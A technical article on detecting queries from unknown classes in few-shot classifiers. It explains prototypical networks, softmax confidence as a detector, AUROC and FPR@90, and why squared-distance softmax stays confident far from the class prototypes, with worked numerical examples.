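# Out-of-distribution detection in few-shot classifiers

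## Few-shot classifiers and queries from unknown classes

Few-shot classification sorts inputs into classes that have only a few labelled examples each, usually fewer than twenty. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that a classifier should not classify because they come from a different distribution than its training data. In few-shot out-of-distribution detection, a system receives a few examples of each of several new classes, then must sort further inputs into those classes and reject any that belong to none of them.

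Few-shot classifiers need to detect queries from unknown classes when labels are expensive and nobody has a full list of the classes. Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, point to scientific and medical data, where an expert would have to search a whole dataset to find every class in it. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks*, describe a chatbot for managing teleconferences. Its builder may supply fewer than twenty sample sentences for each type of request, such as booking an appointment or ending the meeting. Users will still type things like "My birthday is coming!", which fit none of these types.

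### A 5-way 5-shot episode

Researchers train and test few-shot classifiers on many small tasks called episodes. Episodes often come from miniImageNet, which has 100 classes with 600 small colour photographs each. The usual split has 64 base classes for training, 16 classes for validation and 20 novel classes for testing. Researchers use the base classes to train the feature extractor, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The network processes images from the novel classes only at test time.

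A 5-way 5-shot test episode starts with five labelled images from each of five of the novel classes. These 25 images form the support set, the only examples from which the classifier can learn the five classes. The classifier is then tested on unlabelled images, called queries. In an ordinary few-shot test, every query shows one of the five classes. In *HyperMix*, Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) instead used 20 queries per episode, with ten from the five classes and ten unknown queries from novel classes outside the episode. They averaged their results over 400 random episodes.

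Suppose the five classes are dalmatian, lion, vase, school bus and electric guitar, and one query shows a malamute. A standard few-shot classifier computes a score for each class in the support set and outputs the class with the highest score. It has no output for "none of these", so it will probably label the malamute a dalmatian. It also assigns one of the five classes to every other unknown query, so it gets all ten unknown queries wrong, however well it classifies the ten from known classes.

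### The prototypical network

Many methods for rejecting unknown queries start from a simple classifier that Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. It handles a query in four steps.

1. **Embed.** The feature extractor $f$ turns each support image and the query into a vector, the embedding. Training aims to place images of the same class close together.
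2. **Average.** For each class $k$, the classifier takes the mean of the embeddings of its support examples $S_k$. This mean is the prototype of the class:
$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$
3. **Measure distance.** The classifier computes the distance $d_k$ from the query's embedding to each prototype. Snell and colleagues mostly used squared Euclidean distance. The mean suits this choice, since it is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the support examples.
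4. **Apply softmax.** The negative distances serve as the scores of the classes, or logits. Softmax exponentiates them and divides each by the total, so that they become probabilities that add up to one:
$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Say a query lies at squared distances 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the prototypes of dalmatian, lion, vase, school bus and electric guitar. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.050, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002, and they sum to 0.445. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 82.6%, 11.2%, 4.1%, 1.5% and 0.6%, so the classifier outputs "dalmatian".

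Training follows the same steps on episodes from the base classes. The loss for each training query is $-\log p$ of the correct class, and gradient descent adjusts the feature extractor to lower it. Only the feature extractor has weights to train, so a new task requires no further training, only an average for each of the five classes. On miniImageNet, the original network classified 68.2% of queries correctly in 5-way 5-shot episodes and 49.4% in 5-way 1-shot episodes. Random guessing would give 20% in both cases.

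Every query in this training belongs to a class in its support set, so the loss doesn't train the model to handle queries from other classes. The formula also assumes that the query belongs to one of the support classes. Snell and colleagues showed that the formula matches a standard statistical calculation of how probable each cluster is, given that a point comes from one of several equally common clusters. With squared Euclidean distance, the clusters are round and have equal spread.

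The tests include two other families of few-shot classifier. One adapts the network by taking gradient steps on the support set, either through plain fine-tuning or from starting weights chosen so that a few steps suffice, as in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Jeong and Kim's *OOD-MAML* extends MAML to detect unknown classes. The other family uses a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the support embeddings as input and outputs the weights of a classifier for the episode. In their basic form, these classifiers also assign all their probability to the classes in the support set.

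### Softmax confidence as a detector

The simplest way to add rejection is to reuse the probabilities that the classifier already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this for classifiers with plentiful training data in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used the largest class probability after softmax, often called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a confidence score. The user picks a cut-off and rejects any input that scores below it. With a cut-off of 0.6, the query in the example above is accepted as a dalmatian because it scores 0.826, while a query that scores 0.45 is rejected. The method requires no extra training and no examples of unknown inputs.

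Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as an estimate of the chance of being right. Even so, a real digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time. A detector can therefore work with badly inflated probabilities, as long as known inputs tend to score higher than unknown ones. This is less certain in few-shot classifiers, because softmax depends only on the differences between the distances, not on how large they all are.

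### AUROC and FPR@90

Raising the cut-off rejects more unknown queries but also more known ones. Papers therefore report measures that do not depend on one author's choice of cut-off. Two such measures are common. To illustrate them, the table gives invented softmax confidences for ten known and ten unknown queries.

| Queries | Softmax confidence, highest first |
|---|---|
| Known | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.72, 0.61, 0.42 |
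| Unknown | 0.94, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.53, 0.47, 0.40, 0.35 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known query gets a higher score than a random unknown one. For example, ten known and ten unknown queries make 100 pairs, and if the known query has the higher score in 75 of them, the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

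FPR@90, the false positive rate at 90% recall, is the share of unknown queries that the detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 90% of the known queries. In this example, a cut-off of 0.61 accepts nine of the ten known queries. It also accepts five of the ten unknown queries as members of a known class, so the FPR@90 is 50% even though the AUROC is 75%. Lower is better, and a random detector would have an FPR@90 of 90%.

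Neither measure shows whether an accepted query was assigned to the right class, so papers also report classification accuracy. Neither measure depends on how common unknown queries are, but the share of rejections that are correct does. At the cut-off of 0.61, the detector rejects one in ten known queries and half of unknown queries. When half of all queries are unknown, as in the episodes of Mehta and colleagues, five out of six rejections are correct. If only one query in a hundred were unknown, about one rejection in twenty would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned for this reason that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

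### What changes from ordinary out-of-distribution detection

In the ordinary setting, the known classes stay the same from training to use, and the classifier has seen many examples of each. Hendrycks and Gimpel's image classifiers, for instance, learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 50,000 images. In a few-shot test, each episode has its own known classes.

Kvinge and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of dog photographs. If the support set contains Newfoundlands and pugs, queries that show a Labrador or a Tibetan terrier are unknown. If the next support set includes Labradors, they become known, although neither the photographs nor the network's weights have changed. A detector that had learned in advance to recognize strange images could not make this distinction, because a Labrador is as normal a dog as a pug. Deciding whether a query belongs to a known class therefore requires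 comparing it with the support set.

A feature extractor trained on 64 base classes has seen neither the five known classes of a test episode nor the classes of the unknown queries. If its embeddings signal unfamiliarity, they may well do so for both groups. The problem is worst when the test images come from a different dataset. Kvinge and colleagues remark that a few-shot model in that position could be described as working entirely out of distribution, even on known queries.

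Unknown queries also vary in how closely they resemble the known classes. Researchers call them near out-of-distribution when they come from other classes of the same dataset, and far out-of-distribution when they come from a different kind of data. The Labrador among the pugs is near, and so are the unknown queries of Mehta and colleagues. Standard tests of ordinary detectors have tended to use far queries, commonly by mixing random noise or handwritten digits into a set of colour photographs.

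Near cases, where unknown inputs resemble known ones, are generally harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel found early signs of this when they tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. Softmax confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. However, when they held out some subjects of a news collection as unknown, the AUROC reached 92% in one test and 95% in another, even though known and unknown stories came from the same source. The same procedure gave 75% on online discussion groups. Difficulty probably depends more on how much two classes overlap in the embedding than on whether they share a dataset.

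### Names and origin of the task

Much of the literature on this problem uses the term few-shot open-set recognition. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes that were absent in training. *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* (2021) explains that established open-set methods build their detectors from rich data on the known classes, so they overfit and perform worse when each class has only a few examples.

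Out-of-distribution detection is a broader term than open-set recognition. It can cover noise, images from another domain, and distorted pictures of a known class, whereas the unknown inputs in open-set recognition come from new classes, typically in the same dataset. When the unknown queries in a few-shot test are near the known classes, both terms describe the same experiment, and results from each line of work are relevant to the other. Kvinge and colleagues prefer the term out-of-support detection, which highlights the fact that the unknown queries come from the same data as the known ones and only lack labelled examples.

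*Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Wang, Vicol, Triantafillou, Liu and Zemel, was the first work to use this name for the problem. They submitted it in 2019 and presented it in July 2020 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They defined the task, introduced its first benchmarks, and called the unknown queries "out-of-episode". Kvinge and colleagues credit them with stating the problem first.

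Also in 2019, Tan and colleagues trained a prototypical network both to classify short texts from few examples and to reject those outside its domain. They believed they were the first to do this. In their chatbot data, people had marked 29% of the test messages as out of domain, whereas in image benchmarks, the unknown queries usually come from classes left out of the support set.

In *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (2020), Liu, Kang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same test from open-set recognition research. They noted that few-shot research had dealt with small samples and open-set research with unseen classes, but hardly anyone had studied both together. Each episode paired five known classes from miniImageNet with five unknown ones, and they measured detection by AUROC over 600 episodes.

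## How softmax turns distances into confidence

A prototypical network computes its softmax confidence from the distances between a query and every prototype. With squared Euclidean distance, the usual choice, this confidence can stay the same or rise towards 100% as the query moves away from all the prototypes.

### The term that cancels

Write $z = f(x)$ for the embedding of the query. Its squared distance to the prototype $c_k$ expands into three terms:

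$$d_k = \|z - c_k\|^2 = z\cdot z - 2\,z\cdot c_k + c_k\cdot c_k$$

The dot multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so $z\cdot z$ is the squared length of the query's embedding. No prototype appears in it, and it has the same value for every class. Softmax therefore has the factor $e^{-z\cdot z}$ in its numerator and in every term of its denominator:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-z\cdot z}\,e^{2z\cdot c_k - c_k\cdot c_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z\cdot z}\,e^{2z\cdot c_j - c_j\cdot c_j}} = \frac{e^{2z\cdot c_k - c_k\cdot c_k}}{\sum_j e^{2z\cdot c_j - c_j\cdot c_j}}$$

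The factor cancels and leaves a linear classifier. The score of class $k$ is $w_k\cdot z + b_k$, with weights $w_k = 2c_k$ and bias $b_k = -c_k\cdot c_k$. Snell and colleagues derived this form in their original paper. They were concerned with accuracy, and suggested that a linear classifier is sufficient because the feature extractor can learn all the non-linearity the task needs.

The loss of $z\cdot z$ matters a great deal for detection because that term holds most of the information about how remote a query is. When a query moves far away, $z\cdot z$ grows with the square of the query's length and makes all the distances large. The terms that remain grow only in proportion to the length and can have either sign.

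The same thing happens with any logits. If $a$ is any number and $s_k$ is the logit of class $k$, then

$$\frac{e^{s_k + a}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + a}} = \frac{e^a\,e^{s_k}}{e^a\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. If each of the five squared distances in the earlier dalmatian example were larger by 1,000, the query's confidence would still be 82.6%.

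A query can be far from all five prototypes and still get a confident prediction. Five prototypes always lie in a flat slice of the embedding space, and this slice has at most four dimensions. If a query starts in the slice and moves a distance $h$ at right angles to it, all five squared distances increase by $h^2$, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the softmax confidence doesn't change. A move of about 31.6 adds 1,000 to each squared distance. The embeddings of Snell and colleagues have 1,600 dimensions on miniImageNet, so at least 1,596 dimensions are at right angles to the slice.

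The exponential function also turns small leads into high confidence. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 95.3%, whether the squared distances are 1 and 4 or 1,001 and 1,004. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that in ordinary classifiers, small additions to the logits often produce confident predictions because the exponential grows so fast, and that softmax rarely spreads probability evenly across classes for unknown inputs.

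### An example with two prototypes

Suppose the embedding has two dimensions and the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (2, 0). A query at $(x, y)$ has squared distances $x^2 + y^2$ and $(x-2)^2 + y^2$. The first class leads by the difference, $4 - 4x$, so its probability is

$$p(1 \mid x, y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 4x)}}$$

The vertical coordinate $y$ has dropped out. The table gives the confidence for six queries.

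| Query | Distance to the nearest prototype | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), on the first prototype | 0 | 0.982 |
| (1, 0), midway between the prototypes | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.9997 |
| (−10, 0) | 10 | practically 1 |
| (0, 100) | 100 | 0.982 |
| (1, 100) | about 100 | 0.5 |

The queries at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally far from the nearest prototype, but the first gets the lowest possible confidence and the second gets higher confidence than a query that coincides with a prototype. The query at (0, 100) is fifty times as far from the first prototype as the prototypes are from each other, yet it gets the same confidence as a query at that prototype. Confidence depends only on a query's distance from the line $x = 1$, where the two classes tie, so it measures ambiguity between the classes rather than distance from them.

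No cut-off can fix this. A cut-off of 0.6 rejects only queries in a narrow vertical strip, from $x = 0.90$ to $x = 1.10$, and accepts the rest of the plane. A cut-off of 0.95 widens the strip to run from $x = 0.26$ to $x = 1.74$. Any cut-off above 0.982 rejects queries that sit exactly on a prototype but still accepts the query at (−10, 0).

The score does work for unknown queries that fall between known classes. If the malamute's embedding lies midway between the dalmatian and lion prototypes, its confidence will be low and the classifier can reject it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes this region more generally. If a user is willing to reject 5% of known inputs, softmax confidence flags an unknown input only if it lies, roughly, closer to a boundary between classes than 95% of the training data. A detector that estimates the density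 of the training data in feature space can flag an unknown input anywhere outside the clusters.

### Confidence far from the prototypes

Let a query start at any point and move a distance $r$ in a fixed direction $u$, where $u$ has length 1. The lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is then

$$2r\,u\cdot(c_k - c_j) + \text{a constant}$$

If one class has a larger $u\cdot c_k$ than all the others, its lead over each of them grows without limit and its probability tends to 1. If two or more classes tie for the largest $u\cdot c_k$, the differences between their logits stay constant and the confidence tends to a value below 1.

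In the example, the classes tie only along the vertical line through the origin, which includes (0, 100). A query that is also 100 from the origin, but one degree to the left of straight up, has a confidence of 0.99998.

In a large embedding, confidence can rise much more slowly. A typical random direction in 1,600 dimensions is at about 89 degrees to the line through two given prototypes, so a query moving that way has to travel about forty times as far as one moving along the line to gain the same lead. The classifier's confidence may therefore barely change at moderate distances, and a detector that relies on confidence falling still fails.

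Snell and colleagues' network also restricts where embeddings can lie. Each of its blocks contains a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the final embedding has no negative coordinates. A query therefore could not land at (−10, 0), but it could land at (0, 100) or at the mirror image of (−10, 0), which is (12, 0), where the classifier is equally certain of the second class.

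### Plain distance and cosine similarity

Kvinge and colleagues describe a prototypical network that uses softmax over plain Euclidean distances instead of squared ones. On the same embedding, both versions choose the nearest prototype and so output the same class, but their confidences can be very different.

With plain distance in the two-prototype example, a query on the first prototype is at distance 0 from it and 2 from the second, which gives a confidence of 0.881. At (−10, 0) the distances are 10 and 12, so the confidence is again 0.881. At (0, 100) the distances are 100 and about 100.02, and the confidence drops to 0.505.

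The triangle inequality explains the cap of 0.881. The distances from a query to two prototypes can never differ by more than the distance between the prototypes, so

$$p(k \mid x) \le \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\|c_j - c_k\|}}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence of a query exactly on prototype $k$. With plain distance, no query can score higher than this by moving away from the prototype. Plain distance also lets a detector reject the query at (0, 100), but it can't separate (−10, 0) from the prototype, because the two have the same score.

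The cap on confidence has little effect if the prototypes are far apart. For two prototypes at a distance of 10, it is 0.99995. Very far from the prototypes, plain distance gives probabilities that depend only on the direction $u$, because the distance to each prototype approaches $r - u\cdot c_k$ plus a shared constant. In a typical random direction in 1,600 dimensions, the distances to two prototypes 10 apart would differ by about 0.25, giving a confidence of about 0.56. With squared distance, confidence in the same direction would approach 1 as the query moved farther away. These comparisons hold the embedding fixed, but a network trained with plain distance would learn a different embedding, with its own spacing between prototypes.

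Cosine similarity is another common choice. It is the cosine of the angle between the query and a prototype, as seen from the origin:

$$\cos(z, c_k) = \frac{z\cdot c_k}{\|z\|\,\|c_k\|}$$

The length of $z$ drops out before softmax is applied, so making $z$ ten times as long doesn't change the score. *CosFace* (2018), a paper on face recognition, normalizes embeddings to remove differences in length and make the network rely on angles.

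Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no class can lead by more than 2 before scaling. With $N$ classes and temperature $T$, the confidence cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-2/T}}$$

For five classes, this cap is 0.649 at a temperature of 1 and practically 1 at a temperature of 0.01. A query reaches the cap only if it points straight at one prototype and directly away from the other four. If the five prototypes are spread evenly and as far apart as possible, each pair has a cosine of −0.25, and a query that points straight at one of them gets a confidence of only 0.466 at a temperature of 1.

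Confidence this low is a problem in training because the loss stays high even when the classifier is right. Networks that use cosines therefore multiply them by a scale factor, the inverse of the temperature. *CosFace* derives the minimum scale needed to reach a chosen probability. For the five evenly spread prototypes, a confidence of 0.99 needs a scale of about 4.8, or a temperature of 0.21. *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (2021) instead lets the network learn the scale along with its other weights.

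A large scale brings back the original problem. *AdaCos* (2019), another face recognition paper, calculates that with ten classes and cosines from 0 to 1, a scale of 5 allows probabilities up to 0.94. It warns that an oversized scale gives very high probabilities even to inputs almost at right angles to their class. This happens because softmax is shift-invariant, so a query with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 to two classes gets the same confidence as one with cosines of 0.1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.01, that confidence is 0.99995, although the second query hardly resembles either class.

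In ordinary classifiers, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) uses this kind of softmax to detect unknown inputs. Its network predicts the scale, which can lower the confidence for an unusual input even if the cosines stay the same. Cosine similarity may also lower accuracy. On miniImageNet, Snell and colleagues classified queries substantially more accurately with squared Euclidean distance. They suspected that the mean suits squared distance better than cosine distance.

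### The line through two prototypes

Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty*, identified softmax's shift invariance as one cause of overconfidence in few-shot classifiers. A query far from every prototype has low logits for all classes, but they pointed out that small differences between these logits can still produce high confidence.

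To illustrate this, they considered queries on the line through two prototypes, outside the segment between them. These queries have the form $z = c_1 + t(c_2 - c_1)$, with $t \le 0$ on the side of the first prototype and $t \ge 1$ on the side of the second. According to their third equation, the confidence is the same everywhere on either side:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\|c_2 - c_1\|}}$$

This is correct for plain distance, and it matches the constant 0.881 in the example. However, the classifier in their second equation uses squared distance. If $D$ is the distance between the prototypes, squared distance gives

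$$p(1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D^2(1 - 2t)}}$$

This confidence keeps rising as $t$ becomes more negative. In the example, $D = 2$, so the query at (−10, 0) corresponds to $t = -5$. The first class leads by 4 at the prototype and by 44 at (−10, 0). The error doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion, since squared distance behaves worse than the paper's equation implies.

Willette and colleagues also trained few-shot classifiers on simple two-dimensional tasks, such as separating two interlocking half-moons, and mapped the uncertainty of the predictions across the plane. The standard methods made highly confident predictions in areas with no examples. Willette and colleagues' method spreads probability more evenly across the classes when the energy is high, that is, when every logit is low.

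### Linear heads and ReLU networks

The problem also affects few-shot classifiers that never compute a distance. Plain fine-tuning often adds a linear layer, or head, on top of the feature extractor, and some hypernetworks output the weights of such a head. Each class then has a score $w_k\cdot z + b_k$, the same form that squared distance takes after the cancellation. The leads again grow in proportion to $r$, and confidence tends to 1 in any direction without a tie. Willette and colleagues note that linear softmax classifiers share this weakness with prototypical networks.

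*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for the input itself. The result applies to networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs and a linear output layer.

1. **Divide the input space.** A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$.
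2. **Scale the input up.** Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region.
3. **Compare the logits.** In that region, the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$. The gap between two classes grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless their entries in $Vx$ are equal.
4. **Apply softmax.** The probability of the class with the largest entry in $Vx$ tends to 1.

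The theorem holds for almost every input, as long as no region has a matrix $V$ with two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it unless its output is constant.

They did not discuss few-shot learning, but their theorem applies to some few-shot classifiers. MAML and other gradient-based methods change a network's weights but not its architecture, so a ReLU network is still a ReLU network after adapting to the support set. The theorem also covers a prototypical network with squared distance and a ReLU feature extractor. Once the support set has fixed the prototypes, the squared norm of the query's features cancels in the softmax, so the whole classifier, from pixels to logits, is equivalent to a ReLU network with a linear output layer. Unsquared distance and cosine similarity do not have this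 linear form, so the theorem does not extend to them.

Hein and colleagues point out that changing the temperature does not help, because dividing the logits by a fixed number makes the gap grow more slowly but still without limit. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) show in *Know Your Limits* that other measures of uncertainty have a similar problem. Under mild conditions, both entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, and measures of disagreement among several networks settle at fixed values as a single feature of the input becomes extreme. A reliable detector should instead become more and more uncertain. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) repeats the result and concludes that using several ReLU classifiers together does not avoid the problem.

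In a prototypical network, entropy depends only on the class probabilities. As derived above, the $z\cdot z$ term cancels in the softmax that produces those probabilities, so it does not affect entropy.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) showed in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence approaches 1 only if the lead of one logit over every other grows without limit. Networks with layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input separately, avoid this because their logits stay bounded. Batch normalization, which the network of Snell and colleagues uses, keeps the logits bounded on the training data, but a distant test input can still produce extreme ones.

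Bounded logits prevent confidence from tending to 1, but it can still be high, since the cap for plain distance is 0.99995. Training on examples of unknown inputs isn't a complete solution either. In a two-dimensional example by Rashid and colleagues, a network trained this way was less confident just outside the data but highly confident again farther away. Their fix adds a class whose logit grows faster than the others.

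A softmax classifier can have low confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits fade to zero far from the training data, give almost equal probabilities to all classes there. If the logit of each class in the two-prototype example were $4e^{-d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the squared distance to the class's prototype, the confidence would be 0.981 on the first prototype but 0.5 at (−10, 0) and (0, 100), where both logits would be almost zero.

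### Images with bounded pixels

The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs scaled up indefinitely. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But this maximum doesn't determine where an image's embedding lies relative to the prototypes, so whether real queries land in the regions of false confidence has to be tested empirically.

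In ordinary image classifiers, inputs far from the training data seem to land in high-confidence regions less often than the theory might suggest. Pearce and colleagues use "far" to mean unfamiliar image datasets with normal pixel values. They report that softmax confidence detects such inputs with AUROCs from 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points. These results would be hard to explain if far inputs usually landed in high-confidence regions.

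The first of the two reasons Pearce and colleagues offer is that a trained network extracts features that distinguish its own classes. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of these features, so their embeddings tend to be shorter. In a linear head without biases, the length of the embedding acts as an inverse temperature, so a shorter embedding gives lower confidence.

The other reason is how the classes are arranged. In trained networks, the weight vectors of the final layer have similar lengths and spread out almost evenly, which leaves a larger region of low confidence between them. Pearce and colleagues tested this by training a small network on three classes of handwritten digits, with clothing images as the unknown inputs. They fixed the final weights in various arrangements and trained the rest. All versions classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or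 freely trained weights reached a high AUROC.

When softmax confidence did fail, it was more often because the embeddings of unknown images overlapped with those of the training data than because they were far away. A score based on distance would not detect images whose embeddings overlap with the training data either.

Few-shot classifiers may not benefit from the same two effects. Pearce and colleagues studied networks that had learned their features and final weights together, for the same classes. In a few-shot episode, the prototypes come from a handful of examples of new classes, and nothing forces them to have similar lengths or spread out evenly.

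A short embedding can also give high confidence in a prototypical network. At $z = 0$, the score of class $k$ is $-c_k\cdot c_k$, so the class with the shortest prototype has the highest score. The classes get equal confidence only if all prototypes have the same length. In the two-prototype example, the first prototype is at the origin, and a query embedded there gets a confidence of 0.982.

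## What having few labelled examples adds to the problem

Pearce and colleagues identified two effects that help ordinary classifiers detect out-of-distribution inputs: the classes are evenly spread, and the features are filtered for those classes. Few-shot classifiers may get less help from these effects, and they also have to estimate where each class lies from a handful of examples.

### Overlap and extrapolation in ordinary classifiers

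Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each cause of failure costs. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on one of five datasets and tested how well it could detect images from the other four. They repeated this for each dataset and compared three scores:

- **Entropy of the softmax probabilities.** The average AUROC was 88.4%.
- **Entropy at a temperature of 10.** Very large logits can make many probabilities round to exactly 1, which leaves inputs tied. A higher temperature breaks these ties. The AUROC was again 88.4%, so rounding cost nothing.
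- **Density of the training data.** This score fits a set of Gaussian clusters to the training embeddings and flags inputs that lie outside them. The AUROC was 92.6%.

Pearce and colleagues attributed the density score's 4.2-point advantage mainly to extrapolation, meaning softmax's high confidence on inputs far from the training data. The 4.2 points also include the effect of similar known classes, which lead the network to rightly assign low confidence to some known inputs.

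They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to overlap between the embeddings of known and unknown images. Because this figure is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the density estimate.

| Training dataset | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
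| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.0 | 17.5 |

Extrapolation hurt performance more than overlap did on the two simple greyscale datasets, but less on the three datasets of colour photographs. Few-shot benchmarks such as miniImageNet are more like the colour photographs. Their unknown queries also usually come from the same dataset as the known ones, which should increase overlap further.

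Overlap almost disappeared when Pearce and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on a smaller dataset. Across five such datasets, including ones of pets and flowers, the average AUROC was 99.5% for entropy and rounded to 100% for the density score. However, these networks had still trained on the known classes, and the unknown images came from unrelated datasets.

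### The arrangement of classes in an episode

Pearce and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an ordinary classifier's training loss is lowest when its class weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. With $N$ classes, the cosine between any two is then $-1/(N-1)$. Each class's embeddings gather around the direction of its weight vector, so the embedding of an input with an unusual combination of features tends to point away from all of these directions and get low confidence. If the weight vectors are not evenly spread, an embedding that points further from the nearest class does not always get lower confidence.

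In trained networks with many classes, however, related ones such as different dog breeds pointed in somewhat similar directions.

Few-shot training can spread out the base classes but not the prototypes of a new episode. For example, in an episode with four dog breeds and a school bus, the dog prototypes may lie close together, with the bus far from them. A query from outside these classes, such as a lorry, would then be much closer to the bus than to any dog, and softmax would confidently label it a school bus. This is an inference from how the classifier computes its prototypes, not a measured result.

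Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2023) corrected part of the problem in *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* by subtracting a mean embedding from every embedding and rescaling the result to length 1. This helped all the methods they tested. The correction removes differences in length between embeddings but does not force the five classes to spread out evenly. It also discards the length of the query's embedding, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images in ordinary classifiers.

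### Features trained on other classes

To demonstrate the filtering effect, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on tiny black-and-white images of digits and then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained traces of digits.

In a few-shot classifier, the feature extractor is trained on the base classes. If these include several dog breeds, the extractor will respond to both a dalmatian and a malamute, and filtering cannot make the malamute look unfamiliar even when only the dalmatian is in the support set. If the base classes include nothing like either animal, the extractor may respond weakly to both.

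Filtering can also remove information that the new task needs. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, call this supervision collapse. ImageNet, for example, puts all commercial airliners in one class, so a network can classify its images without preserving the differences between airliners. If an episode has one model of airliner as a known class and another as an unknown query, the two may get almost the same embedding.

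Doersch and colleagues trained a prototypical network on 712 ImageNet classes, then found the nine nearest neighbours of images from held-out classes, searching both training and held-out classes. Only 5% of the neighbours belonged to the same class as the query image. Many of the others for a given image came from a single wrong training class. A knot was matched with gila monsters and other reptiles, a bassoon with letter openers, and a screw with buckeyes, which are shiny brown seeds. *Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2021) repeated the test and attributed a match with buckeyes to a red circle in the query image.

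One remedy is to train the network to recognize individual images as well as classes. Doersch and colleagues converted half of the training episodes into tasks where every image was its own class. In one configuration, this raised accuracy from 49.9% to 68.5% on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, but only from 56.5% to 58.0% on aircraft models. These results concern classification, so they do not show how much the remedy would help to reject unknown queries.

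Supervision collapse can lead to feature collapse, in which a network maps a region of different inputs to almost the same point. Inputs that share an embedding also share their distances, logits and softmax confidence. Willette and colleagues describe a common countermeasure, bi-Lipschitz regularization, which limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs.

Regularization hardly reduced calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, in few-shot tests on unknown classes from miniImageNet. In 1-shot episodes, the error was 33.2% for both an ordinary prototypical network and a regularized one. In 5-shot episodes, it was 47.1% for the ordinary network and 46.8% for the regularized one. The regularization keeps different images apart, but this does not ensure that images of the same new class end up together.

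### How much novel classes overlap

The nearest-neighbour test mostly shows overlap between novel classes and base classes, but base classes do not appear in a test episode. Detection suffers when novel classes overlap with each other. Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues measured this directly in *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2022).

The mean imposture factor is based on the distance between each image and the mean embedding of all the images in a class. For each image from another class, it takes the share of the class's own images that are farther from the mean than this outsider, then averages these shares over all outsiders and classes. It is 0% if every image is closer to the mean of its own class than any outsider is. It equals 100% minus the AUROC of a detector that uses the distance to the true mean of a single class.

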